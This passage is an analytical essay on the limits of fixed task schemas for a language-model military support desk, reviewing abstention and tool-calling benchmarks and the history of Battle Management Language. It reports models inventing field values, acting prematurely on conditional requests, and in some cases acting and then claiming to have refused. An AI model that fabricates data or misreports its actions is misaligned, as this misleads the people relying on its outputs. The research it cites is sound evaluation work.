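This entry gives the model no new power over the supply system. When the executor receives the entry, it places no order and starts a fixed procedure, such as asking the caller a question or alerting a clerk. The model selects the reason from a short list, so the entry doesn't allow free text again.

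### Do models use the option?

Some models ignore a no-match option in the schema. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models how people had reacted to social media posts. The models saw the number of replies but none of the text, so they could only describe a reaction by inventing it. They answered in prose, in a form that offered "insufficient evidence" as a value, or in a form that required a substantive answer. The table shows how often five of the models invented a reaction.

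| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form that requires an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Adding one extra value to the form stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing reactions. The nine downloadable models, which an army could run on its own machines, still invented them in 60% to 100% of cases with that value available.

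Usman then used constrained decoding to enforce the form on five of the downloadable models, with 40 trials each. None of them chose the extra value in the fields that described the replies. Two models used it a total of 12 times in a less important field that rated how controversial the post was, so the decoding engine was not blocking the value.

Opus did well on the form that required an answer mainly because it broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. Constrained decoding on the support desk would prevent that. A written instruction not to guess is a weak substitute for being able to break the format, since it made no difference to four of the six models that Usman tested with the required form.

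Short lists of values can make the problem worse. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quote was available. The lists on the support desk's forms therefore need the "not_stated" value most.

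Lee's tests came closer to the desk's choice. Restricting small models to a list of tools often made them worse at choosing "None". Lee also recorded how much of the first token's probability the restriction removed. Below about 0.48, the amount didn't predict whether the restriction would spoil an answer, but above that the damage rose steeply. A desk that logs the same figure could start by querying calls above 0.5, then adjust the threshold using its own recordings. Lee's models had at most four billion parameters, so a larger model may need a different threshold.

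### Five kinds of misfit

The bridge request fails to fit the list in five ways, and the best response differs for each.

| Misfit | Reject | Use the nearest listed task | Invent a value | Ask the caller | Hand over to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted task: divert the water trucks | Safe only if the caller has another way to get help | Sends a helicopter, or more water | Makes the wrong form look complete | Can't add the task to the list | Best, because a clerk can call the transport unit |
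| Compound or conditional request: fetch the wounded if the road is open | Loses the road check, which the desk could do | Does one part and drops the rest | Treats the road as open | Can split the request into steps | Best if one step depends on another |
| Missing field: no precedence given | Wastes a call that one answer could complete | Doesn't supply the detail | Passes every check | Best | Needed if the caller can't answer |
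| Value outside the permitted set: the road isn't a named route | Safe, but leaves the road unchecked | Reports on a different road | Has the same effect | Helps if the road has another name | Best if the road really is unlisted |
| Implied task: someone must treat the wounded on the way | Stops the whole request | Does only what the caller said | May create an order that nobody approved | Works if someone planned the question | Best, if the clerk knows the work |

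Using the nearest listed task is the most dangerous of these responses because the result looks like success. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, measured how often this happens in a different field. They gave ten small models 716 requests each to turn into a fixed form. The requests were to place software on a computer network. The correct response to 195 of them was an empty form, because they were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or about something the system didn't support.

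Across all models and prompts, 43% of the answers to those 195 requests contained a requirement anyway. Most often, the model kept one part it could express, such as where to run the software, and dropped the rest without saying so. The desk makes the same mistake when it records "two wounded" and leaves out "nothing can land there".

When the prompt contained only written instructions, the models rejected between 0% and 80% of the invalid requests. With worked examples and some reasoning before the answer, the best of them rejected 191 of the 195. But when Ahmed and colleagues reworded the requests as operators might write them, with background, typing errors or a different order, the rejection rate fell in 15 of 16 set-ups of the strongest models, by up to 18.8 percentage points. A brigade that tests its no-match option only on cleanly worded requests will probably overestimate how well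 it will work on requests sent by radio.

These 716 requests were first written for *Intent Engine* (2026), a system that added ordinary validation software to a language model. The system accepted only 3 of the 195 invalid requests. Such software can reliably catch a contradiction between two fields, but it couldn't catch the helicopter problem because the desk's form doesn't record whether a helicopter can land.

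Conditional requests also carry the risk that a model will act on the first half too early. In *AgentAbstain*, a set of 263 paired tasks by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a user asks an assistant to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Several models cancelled the flight before detecting that they couldn't rebook as instructed, which left the traveller without a flight. Similarly, a desk that diverts the water trucks before checking the road could strand both the trucks and the wounded.

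Each pair in *AgentAbstain* has one version that the model should carry out and one that it should not. On average, the 17 models got both versions right in 67% of pairs when the second version lacked a tool that the job needed, but in only 33% when it contained contradictory instructions. An unlisted task may therefore be easier for the desk's model to recognise than a familiar task with a condition that changes it.

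A value the model invents can do lasting damage even if the caller supplies the right one a moment later. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The model chose Apple and added it. When the user then named a different company, the model added that too and left Apple on the list. A similar error on the support desk would send out two ambulances, one of them to the wrong place.

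Implied tasks are the hardest to catch because the call doesn't mention them. The sergeant says nothing about unloading the trucks, finding a medic to ride with the wounded, or warning the unit that is waiting for the water. An experienced clerk infers these tasks from knowing the work and the commander's intent, which is the stated purpose behind an operation. A developer can add standing questions to the desk to cover some of these tasks, but only those that somebody has thought of.

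### How well do models recognise unlisted requests?

Researchers were measuring how systems handle requests that fit no listed task before chatbots became common. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues collected 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or checking a travel distance, and 1,200 that fit none of them for *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). The dataset became known as CLINC150.

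BERT, an early language model that the team trained to sort the requests, put 96.9% of the listed ones under the right intent but identified only 40.3% of the unlisted ones. Treating every low-probability choice as an unlisted request raised that share to 52.3%. The best system in the study identified 66%. People also had trouble telling which requests were unlisted. When the team paid writers to produce requests outside the list, only about 69% of the results were outside it.

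In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) repeated the test with newer models. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they trained on the labelled examples, detected 58.1% of the unlisted requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", detected 85.6%.

Claude caught more of the requests that fit no listed task, but it also turned away more that did fit one. The published scores imply that it wrongly turned away about 3.5% of the listed requests, compared with about 0.2% for RoBERTa. Suppose the desk receives 1,000 calls and 50 of them fit no listed task. At these rates, Claude would let 7 of the 50 through and turn away 33 ordinary requests, while RoBERTa would let 21 through and turn away about 2. For ambulances and supplies, 33 unnecessary questions are probably better than 14 more wrong orders, though that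 depends on how busy the clerks are.

Claude also classified requests accurately when the list changed. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents in half and trained RoBERTa on one half. It scored 0% on the other half because it could only output labels from its training. Claude scored 93.9% on that half after receiving the new list in its prompt. A brigade that keeps finding the same unlisted request in its logs could therefore add a sixth task without training a new model, though it would still have to test the longer list.

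#### Declining to call a tool

Tests of tool calling pose much the same problem with functions instead of intents. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) run *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used ranking of models that includes irrelevance tests, in which no available function suits the request and the model should call none. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that leading models got 80.2% of these tests right on average and open-source models 62.5%.

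Those scores probably overstate the models' ability, because many of the offered functions have nothing to do with the request. An audit in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) also found a shortcut in the two BFCL sets it used. The right answer to all 508 requests that came with just one function was to decline, so a program could handle them correctly by counting the functions.

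*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests a subtler mismatch between the request and the tools. In one example, a user asks for students' grades when the only available tool looks up student records. The model can call a tool, ask for a missing detail, say that it can't help, or answer directly, though a direct answer is always wrong in this test. GPT-4o, which had scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance tests, chose the right response 61.3% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the bridge request is more like the grades example than a question about an unrelated subject.

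Training a model to decline more often can make it reject valid requests. Ross and colleagues added examples of declining to a small model's training, which raised its BFCL irrelevance score from 41.1% to 67.5% but lowered its score for correct calls from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training a larger model on pairs of right and wrong responses avoided this loss.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After training on public data, a small model declined to make a call in 374 of 400 cases when it should have made one. In 255 of them, it replied that it had no access to the tool it had just received. Its score for declining had improved, so a buyer who looked only at that score would have chosen a model that hardly worked. Filtering the training data restored the calls, but the model then made 33 more wrong calls than the original model on 240 irrelevance tests.

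#### Both errors side by side

*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured both errors on 223 pairs of BFCL requests. In each pair, the model should act on the complete request, for example by placing a stock order, and hold back on the other, which lacks a value or function it needs. The table shows the results alongside those from CLINC150 and *AgentAbstain*. For CLINC150, "accepted" means the model didn't label a listed request as out of scope, though it may still have picked the wrong intent.

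| Test | Model | Valid requests accepted | Misfits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, Rodrigues and Vas | RoBERTa | about 99.8% | 58.1% |
| CLINC150, Rodrigues and Vas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 96.5% | 85.6% |
| BFCL pairs, Liu and Han | GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% |
| BFCL pairs, Liu and Han | Gemma-4-31B | 97.8% | 59.2% |
| BFCL pairs, Liu and Han | Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% |
| *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues | Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |

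GPT-5.4 refrained from acting more often than the other models in the BFCL comparison, but it also failed to act on one complete request in six. Gemma and Qwen acted on nearly every complete request and on about two in five incomplete ones.

The official BFCL score doesn't reflect this difference because it excludes the turn on which the model should ask a question. When Liu and Han added a line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points on the affected categories, but its ability to tell complete requests from incomplete ones didn't measurably change. A brigade that chose its model from the official ranking could end up with one that guesses missing details instead of asking for them.

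### Leaving a value unspecified

When a field contains "not_stated", the missing value has to come from somewhere, but not necessarily from the model. In the spacecraft system by Takubo and colleagues, planning software fills such gaps within set limits and can't change anything the operator stated. Some fields can also hold a range, so an operator can give a shortest and longest duration instead of an exact one.

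The desk could treat its evacuation form the same way. Its software may be able to fill in the frequency from the unit's radio records. It can turn "the bridge" into a grid reference if the brigade's map shows only one bridge near the caller. Only the caller can judge how badly hurt the wounded are, so the precedence should stay "not_stated" until the sergeant answers.

Writing "not_stated" takes a few tokens, which adds less than a tenth of a second at the speeds Geng and colleagues measured. Asking a follow-up question takes six or seven seconds on a clear channel, and longer if the sergeant has to repeat the answer. At 150 words a minute, "How urgent are the two patients?" takes about two and a half seconds to say, and a short reply takes about as long. The model then has to process the reply. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 0.98 seconds per request for Claude Haiku 4.5 over the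 internet, with one request in twenty taking more than 1.8 seconds.

Asking the user a question can be well worth the time. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents would succeed about 15 percentage points more often on tasks with unclear goals if their questions were answered. However, models left to decide for themselves when to ask rarely do, and they often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model passed 5%, although users often left requirements out of these tasks. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

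*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents a score that penalises both missed gaps and unnecessary questions. In the same paper, training a model on that score improved its judgement of when to ask. The desk's fixed questions about "not_stated" fields avoid much of this difficulty, because the model only has to notice that a detail is missing.

### Restating the request

In a back-brief, the tool restates the request and waits for the caller to confirm it before acting. This can catch a wrong task or a dropped condition as well as a wrong number. For the bridge request, it might say, "There are two patients at the bridge and no landing site. You want the water trucks to bring them out if the road is open. Is that correct?"

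That is 25 words, which take about 10 seconds to say. With two seconds for a reply and one for the model, the back-brief takes about 13 seconds. If the sergeant corrects something, the desk has to restate the request, which takes that time again. The delay is usually worth it for an ambulance that may drive for half an hour, but hardly for a weather forecast.

The desk can't produce this restatement from its evacuation form, which doesn't include the water trucks or the road. If the model writes the restatement freely, the sergeant may confirm a sentence that differs from the order the executor receives. If software builds it from the form in fixed wording, the restatement will be accurate but will omit whatever the form left out. The sergeant would get "Medical evacuation, two patients, grid 448902, urgent. Confirm." and would have to notice that the warning about landing is missing, which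 is harder than spotting a wrong number.

A better fixed wording would describe what is about to happen: "A helicopter will land at grid 448902 to collect two patients. Confirm." The sergeant, who has just said that nothing can land there, would almost certainly object. Whoever writes these sentences needs to know what each order will cause, including effects not listed on the form.

Software should also decide when to ask for confirmation. On action tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked a question, usually to confirm something, in 78% of runs where the user had asked to review the work first, but in only 16% of runs where the user had told them to act. A sergeant in a hurry is unlikely to ask for a review, so the executor should hold every evacuation order until it receives confirmation.

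### Handing the call to a person

Asking a question or giving a back-brief can't add a missing task to the list. Even after the sergeant confirms that the water trucks should carry the wounded, the desk has no function for diverting them, so a person has to take over.

A model that stops without telling the caller is of little help. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the cases where models should have held back, the models took no harmful action but did not say they had stopped. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have refused. The desk's software can check whether it has placed an order, so it should give the caller a fixed message: "No order placed. Connecting you to a clerk."

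The clerk needs the recording and transcript of the sergeant's call, and the model's explanation of why no task matched. A half-completed evacuation form could mislead the clerk if it contains invented values, so the desk should pass on only what the sergeant said. The clerk can then ask about the road, call the transport unit and find a medic to ride in the truck.

For casualties, the desk should start the handover before it has finished its questions. The software can alert a clerk as soon as the transcript mentions casualties and the model returns no match, then ask about precedence while the clerk picks up. If nobody answers within 15 seconds, the desk should read out the evacuation unit's frequency so the sergeant can call it directly.

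## Why have military orders resisted fixed formats?

A clerk who understands a request for water trucks at a bridge can send them even if the request fits none of her desk's forms. Armies ran into the limits of fixed forms long before language models. Since at least the 1990s, military researchers have tried to put messages into formats that a computer can act on. They did well with reports and routine requests but had much more trouble with the operations order, in which a commander tells subordinate units what to achieve and why.

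### Reports that translate and orders that don't

US forces send much of their routine traffic in the US Message Text Format. Each message is a series of labelled lines divided into fields, and rules limit what many of the fields may contain. Situation reports and requests for artillery fire each have their own layout. The format also has free-text lines, including one for remarks.

In the 1990s, the US military wanted these messages to feed directly into the computer simulations it used for training. Staff called player/controllers typically typed the officers' orders into the simulation and turned its results back into military reports. In a large exercise, the support staff could outnumber the people in training (Kleiner, Carey and Beach, *Communication Mission-Type Orders to Virtual Commanders*, 1998). The research agency DARPA therefore funded "virtual commanders", programs that would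 themselves receive an order and direct the simulated units.

Kleiner and colleagues worked on translating the formatted messages into the language of these programs. A situation report matched the simulation's unit status message, and a call for fire matched its fire request, because the paired messages kept the same data in defined places. The operations order also had a counterpart, but its most important part was free text that depended on ordinary phrasing, each unit's own vocabulary and a broad knowledge of the situation. The team judged that a simple, accurate automatic translation was "currently impossible". For a 1997 demonstration, people who knew both the military and the software had to enter the orders by hand.

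The order did have a fixed outline of five paragraphs, covering the situation, the mission, its execution, administration and logistics, and command and signals. Officers had long accepted these headings, but they still wrote prose under them.

Some of that prose was bad. A typical division or corps order ran to 400 or 500 pages and repeated standing procedures that every unit already had. Commanders mixed up "defeat" and "destroy", which have different military definitions, and told units to attack "aggressively", which added no information. A stricter format could have removed much of this without any loss.

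### From 417 words to a table

To show how much an order could lose, Kleiner and colleagues took the commander's intent from a real corps order, written for an exercise set in Korea. They cut it from 417 words to 214, and then to a table of fewer than 100 words with columns for who, what, when, where and why.

In the plan, an American corps attacks and meets a South Korean army near Hongchon, surrounding the enemy on the corps' eastern flank. The American corps also opens a route for a South Korean corps to pass through and attack north. Comparing the three versions shows what information a subordinate would no longer get.

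| Question | 417 words | 214 words | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contains the surrounded enemy? | The American corps | The South Korean army | Not stated |
| What is the eastern attack for? | Helping to break through and protecting the main attack | Protecting the main attack | Protecting the east flank |
| When will the enemy probably strike the flanks? | Once it expects a breakthrough | No timing given | Not stated |
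| Who guards the artillery and helicopters? | Each forward unit, in its own zone | Not stated | "Counter reconnaissance", with no unit named |
| Why does the South Korean corps pass through? | To attack north and restore the demarcation line | The same | Not stated |
| Is there a chemical threat? | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

Much of what the first cut removed was padding, such as "rapidly and decisively". But the cut also changed the plan by assigning a different army to contain the enemy and removing the eastern attack from the breakthrough. It seems to have introduced a mistake as well. The short version begins with a link-up with FROKA, the First Republic of Korea Army, and ends with the corps linked up with TROKA, the Third. In the original, TROKA only directs what the corps does after the link-up.

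The table leaves out the purpose of the main attack, which is to surround the enemy. Its first row gives the link-up itself as the reason for attacking. If the enemy blocks the road to the link-up point, an officer who has read either prose version can look for somewhere else to close the ring, while an officer who has only the table has a grid reference and doesn't know what the link-up was meant to achieve.

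Four of the seven rows that assign a task leave the "when" column empty. In the same table, the main attack is meant to "defeat" the enemy's counterattack forces, while deep operations (strikes far behind the front) are meant to "destroy" them. The paper criticises other people's orders for mixing terms in the same way.

Kleiner and colleagues argue that defined terms may restrict a commander's style but not the content of the order. Their own example doesn't support this, because it loses some of the order's content, though some of the losses come from careless editing rather than the format. Their scheme allows a trigger event as an entry under "when", so the table could have included what to do once the enemy attacks the flanks. A row for containing the enemy would also have been easy to add.

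For commanders who wanted to add emphasis and personality, they pointed out that Army doctrine already told commanders to give orders to human subordinates face to face, with the written version as a reference and record. But in the same paper, they expected future commanders to be widely dispersed and warned that poor bandwidth or enemy interference may rule out even a video call. The written order would then have to convey everything, so it would need to be clear and still state its purpose.

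### Orders that leave out the method

During the project, somebody suggested that commanders write the main part of the order as a string of standard tasks from the Army's training lists, which would have translated neatly into the simulation's language. The team didn't pursue the idea because it conflicted with mission-type orders, which state the result wanted and leave the method to the subordinate, as Army manuals of the time instructed.

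Suppose a company has orders to move along a set route, occupy a ridge and fire on a bridge. If the enemy crosses at a ford two kilometres away, the company can follow its orders and still fail to stop the crossing. Under a mission-type order to keep the enemy from crossing the river before noon so that the brigade can withdraw, the commander would know to move to the ford.

A fixed format can express that second order. "Keep from crossing" could be a listed task, with the river as the place, noon as the end time and the brigade's withdrawal as the reason. This is close to what Kleiner and colleagues proposed in place of the task strings. It leaves the method to the recipient, who must be able to work one out.

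*Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) makes the same distinction. If the unit receiving an order can plan and has its own resources, the name of the task may be enough. If the order goes to a robot without planning software, someone may have to break the task down into steps that each machine can carry out. Tolk and his colleagues wanted a military command language to handle both cases.

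The support desk's executor, like the robots, needs explicit instructions. "Keep Charlie Company in water until Thursday" is a good mission-type request, but the resupply form requires a quantity and a delivery time. Either the sergeant works these out before calling, or the model does so while filling in the form, without telling the sergeant.

### What the five Ws leave open

Armed forces all over the world use the five Ws: who, what, when, where and why. Tolk and colleagues found them too imprecise for machines. For example, "where" can mean the place where a unit is or where it should act, and in an artillery order those may be many kilometres apart.

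Other parts of an order don't fit well under any of the five. A commander may forbid something, such as crossing a certain line. A human reader would remember that prohibition, but software needs it as an explicit entry it can check. A commander may also order an attack to begin when "the logistical situation" allows. To test that condition, a program needs thresholds for fuel and ammunition. But the fuel required depends on the terrain, the weather and the type of operation, and the ammunition required depends on the enemy and on how well trained the soldiers are.

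Reports can be just as hard to fit into a fixed format. In one example from the paper, a patrol has seen approximately 10 to 12 soldiers, "likely hostile", near a bridgehead. A form that requires a whole number and a choice between friendly and hostile would make the report look more certain than the patrol was. Tolk and colleagues recommend including defined fields for uncertainty, such as a range and a likelihood.

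### A grammar for orders

Kleiner and Carey later worked on Battle Management Language (BML), a formal language for orders and reports that both people and software could read. According to the abstract of a paper by Hieb and Schade (2007), orders have to be unambiguous enough for automatic processing, yet expressive enough to convey a commander's goals and concept of operations. At the time, there was no well-established way to model command intent.

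Ulrich Schade, a linguist, and Michael Hieb developed a grammar for the language. Its basic idea resembles the desk's task schema. Each order begins with a verb from a fixed list, and the verb determines which other parts the order must have. In simplified form, with square brackets around the optional parts, four of the rules are:

```
advance   giver  receiver          route  start  [end]  reason  label  [manner]
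ambush    giver  receiver  target  place  start  [end]  reason  label  [manner]
assist    giver  receiver  action  place  start  [end]  reason  label  [manner]
rest      giver  receiver          place  start   end   reason  label  [manner]
```

The details an order must include depend on the task. An advance needs a route, and an ambush needs a place and a target. An order to advance can omit a finishing time, but an order to rest must say when the rest ends. Each order also has a label, which is a unique name that lets later orders refer to it, and a manner, which covers other details such as the formation to use or how cautiously to move.

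Here is one complete order, as printed by de Reus, de Krom and colleagues, in *BML-enabling national C2 systems for coupling to Simulation*, who left out the reason to keep it short:

```
advance MND-West M_BDE13(NL) along DUCK start at Phase1A label_3_11;
```

Multinational Division West orders the 13th Netherlands Mechanized Brigade to advance along a route called Duck. The start of the advance depends on another item in the plan, Phase1A. Software then turns the order into XML, a text format that puts a named tag around each piece of data. The brigade's name goes inside a tag for the unit that receives the task, and "advance" goes inside a tag for the action.

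Researchers disagreed about how powerful the grammar had to be. Tolk had argued that a regular grammar, which a simple automaton can handle, would be adequate. De Reus and colleagues wanted a context-free grammar so that the software could split "advance to area Alpha as soon as possible" into a what, a where and a when, and a simulator could turn each part into behaviour. In their view, a regular grammar would divide the order into pieces without useful labels. A form with named fields largely avoids this dispute because the field names already label each part of the order.

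### The NATO trials

A NATO research group tested the language at a 2007 conference in Orlando. It connected American, Dutch and Norwegian command systems (the software officers use to plan and share maps) to American, French and Spanish simulators. In the scenario, a brigade commander had to secure an airport and choose between a Dutch and a Norwegian task force for part of the job. Each task force wrote its own plan, and the simulators ran both.

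The connection worked, and the team built it in a few months. Military staff had written the plans, which went into the formal language with only minor changes. De Reus and colleagues nevertheless list several things that caused trouble:

- Plans included backup tasks, such as being ready to support another unit on order.
- Units could change hands during the operation.
- Boundaries and fire coordination lines could come into force or lapse partway through.
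- One order could not start automatically when another finished.

The grammar could make the start of one task depend on another, as the order to the Dutch brigade does. But the simulators did not yet send back reports showing that the earlier task was over.

The simulators could also perform only a limited set of tasks, and each followed its own country's doctrine. Officers using the command systems to plan an attack could therefore order only what the simulators could carry out, much as the sergeant is limited by the five-task desk.

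The trial did not test whether software could read a free-text order. The Dutch system held the order both as prose and as symbols on a map. The researchers took the tasks from the map, ignored the prose, and had the commander choose which unit would do what from drop-down menus in a separate editor. The editor checked each order and required the commander to fill in any missing details. The grammar had rules for command intent, but the trial used only the part for assigning tasks.

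By 2009, the group had run a larger experiment with a team from ten nations, using six command systems and five simulation systems. The next step was a complete NATO operations order in machine-readable form, which Pullen, Ababneh and colleagues published in 2011 in *Testing a NATO OPORD Schema with C-BML*. They tested it with a reconnaissance mission, which a US Army simulation carried out while sending back reports.

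Their schema shows that, after more than a decade, the formal language still covered only part of an order. Individual tasks have fields for the unit, action, place and times, but 14 entries in the order are free text. These are the commander's intent, the concept of operations, all six entries for administration and logistics, both for command and signals, and the remaining descriptions and assumptions. The field for the reason behind each task is optional, so a subordinate may get a formatted task without the detail that a mission-type order depends on most.

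Pullen and colleagues asked in their conclusion whether the order still contained too much free text. They expected to formalise more of it, and pointed out that a request for helicopter evacuation was already highly standardised. A brigade's support desk can reasonably expect to put a single evacuation request on a form, but a plan for moving casualties over three days involves choices and conditions that the form doesn't cover.

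The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, which sets standards for linking simulators, planned to develop the coalition version of the language in three phases, producing first a data model for a set of orders, then a formal grammar, and then an ontology, which defines how the concepts relate to each other. It approved a first standard in 2014 and the successor, C2SIM, in 2020. C2SIM combines the language for orders and reports with a format for describing the starting situation of a scenario. It mainly connects command systems with simulations, for training and for trying out plans. The early hopes for BML were much broader and included commanding real robots and carrying orders between the headquarters of different nations.

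The language was one difficulty, and user acceptance was another. Kleiner and colleagues predicted in 1998 that change would come slowly and only if users accepted it. A formal order benefits a simulator immediately, but the officer who has to write it gains little when every recipient can read prose.

### Remarks and text chat

Soldiers can also get around a form by using text chat. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan relied heavily on chat to coordinate operations, although formatted messages existed for many of the same purposes. Chat is fast, everyone in the chat room can follow the exchange, and a puzzled reader can get an answer within seconds. People may have preferred it for these reasons even where a form could hold everything they wanted to send, so its popularity doesn't prove that the forms were too narrow.

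The remarks lines on completed supply requests would give better evidence. An officer could read a few hundred requests and mark every remark that changes what the recipient should do, such as "The bridge is out, use the north road" but not "Thanks for the quick work yesterday." If most of the marked remarks concern access roads, the form needs a field for them, but if each one is different, more fields won't help much and a person will have to keep reading the remarks.

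### Freestone's case against natural language

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Jamie Freestone argues that ordinary language is a poor way to command machines and that better models won't change that. Freestone therefore argues against dropping forms altogether, even though language models seem to make them unnecessary by letting a commander write or speak normally and leave the rest to the machine.

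The argument starts with how communication evolved. Bees that share genes gain nothing by deceiving each other about where the pollen is, so their signals are reliable. Other animal signals are deceptive, as when a frightened cat arches its back to look bigger than it is. Human language developed among people who were partly allies and partly rivals, and it suits both honesty and deception. It also saves effort by leaving out whatever the listener can work out from the setting, whereas a programming language has to spell everything out.

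Phonetic alphabets, readbacks and standard order formats make military speech more explicit, but soldiers still rely on shared training to understand what is left unsaid. According to Freestone, no battle management language yet serves both communication between people and communication with machines.

An AI agent has to cross that gap whenever it turns a request into a structured call to other software. Freestone gives the example of a user asking for a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The booking system needs a date and a time, so the agent has to decide which Wednesday the user means and how far from seven is acceptable. The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because the model receives its instructions and its data both as text.

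One remedy is to accept only structured prompts. Freestone thinks this improves precision and security at the expense of flexibility and accessibility, and attackers can still get through. Requiring ordinary users to write their requests in JSON is rather like requiring them to learn to program. Freestone thinks back-briefing is often better, even though it is slower.

The support desk instead restricts what the model can produce and lets the sergeant talk freely. This is convenient for the sergeant, but when the model chooses a form, the request still contains all the ambiguity that a structured prompt would have removed.

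Freestone would confine language-model tools to low-stakes work outside operations, such as summarising documents, translating and searching internal databases. Freestone counts anything with more than minor consequences as high stakes. Agents should not issue orders or connect directly to command systems, except in simulations and tightly controlled tests, and a person should approve any output that leads to action outside the system. An agent that makes decisions should have very few options. For example, it might only mark incoming information as important or unimportant.

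Under these rules, the desk could probably look up the weather for a planning office. It could not send an ambulance or place a supply order for a unit in the field unless a person approved it first.

It is hard to dispute that the sergeant's loose phrase has to become an exact value before the supply system can use it. Whether the result is too unreliable depends on how often that value is wrong and whether anyone catches the error. A human clerk hears the same ambiguous sentence, and a model can also receive context, such as the unit's position and what it ordered yesterday.

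Freestone anticipates the comparison with people and says that matching human reliability would not be enough, partly because a machine can't feel shame, face punishment or hold a rank. This argument is about responsibility, so it would still apply if the model never misunderstood anyone. An army could accept it and conclude that an officer must answer for the desk's orders, without limiting the desk to office work.

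Freestone also overstates the contrast with ordinary software by describing the line between instructions and data in a programming language as absolutely clear. For decades, attackers have typed database commands into boxes meant for names or addresses, and badly written programs have run them. Programmers learned to keep commands and data apart with extra controls. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation inside a language model, so the danger is greater there.

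### Can a language model do the translating?

The opposing argument is that language models have removed the obstacle that existed in 1998. Software then could not turn a paragraph of military prose into structured tasks, so somebody had to retype it or persuade commanders to write differently. A current language model can read the 417-word intent and fill in a five-column table, so the simulator receives a formal language that the commander doesn't have to learn.

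Tests of similar work give some support. The best model rarely made a mistake on short spacecraft commands, though models did much worse on real air traffic messages. Both kinds of test used brief instructions with a known answer. An operations order is far longer, its parts depend on each other, and two experienced officers might fill in the table differently. A high score on single commands is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a corps commander's intent.

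The format can still lose information. The Korean example lost its purpose when experienced retired officers translated it, and a model filling in the same table might leave out the same things. A human editor who drops the reason for an attack at least knows that it was there. With a model, the risk is greater if the commander sees only the original prose and the subordinate software receives only the table, because then nobody compares the two.

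Sending both versions avoids some of this. The software gets the structured tasks and people get the commander's own words, much as the 2011 NATO schema kept free text beside its formal tasks. The two versions may disagree, as the long and short versions of the Korean order do about who contains the enemy, so someone has to decide in advance which one takes precedence.

Seeing how officers adapt an order when the situation changes would be a better test of whether a translation had kept the intent than comparing field values, which would not show this. One group of officers would receive the original order and another the formatted version, and then the link-up road would be blocked or the enemy moved. The commander who wrote the order could judge their new plans without knowing which version each officer had read. If the officers with the formatted order more often went on to a link-up point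 that no longer served any purpose, the format would have lost something the commander needed them to know.

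## Which limits do military language-model tools use today?

Armed forces already use language models to write reports, answer questions about procedures and draft plans, mostly with looser limits than the support desk's. To place a tool between open chat and a closed list, it helps to know what the user may ask, what the model may output, what that output can trigger, and who approves it first.

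GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general assistant portal, is among the least restricted of these tools. Its users can build agents, which are assistants set up for a particular job. Staff Sgt. Star is a US Army chatbot for recruiters, and MATE is a Brazilian research tool that answers fighter pilots' questions about tactics. The Spot Report Agent helps officials report events as they happen. COA-GPT, a research system from 2024, planned simulated battles. In the table, "not described" marks points that the published accounts of a tool leave out.

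| Tool | The user may ask for | The model outputs | This can trigger | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil chat | Almost anything in unclassified work | Free text | Not described | Not described |
| GenAI.mil agents | Whatever the builder sets up | Reports, memos, analyses | Multi-step tasks, limits not described | Not described |
| Staff Sgt. Star | Answers about recruiting rules | Text | Not described | The recruiter decides what to do |
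| MATE | Answers from manuals | Free text | Nothing | The pilot decides what to do |
| Spot Report Agent | A report of an event | A spot report | Not described | Not described |
| COA-GPT | A battle plan | One of two commands per unit, with a summary | Attacks in a simulator | A commander |

A tool can be limited in one column but not in another. For example, MATE can output any sentence but has no functions to call, while COA-GPT chooses between two commands, both of which send units to fight.

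### An open portal

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil in December 2025 for about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. An official quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, said that 1.7 million of them had used it by September 2026 and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. A day later, the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher figure. Both figures can be right only if officials count users in different ways.

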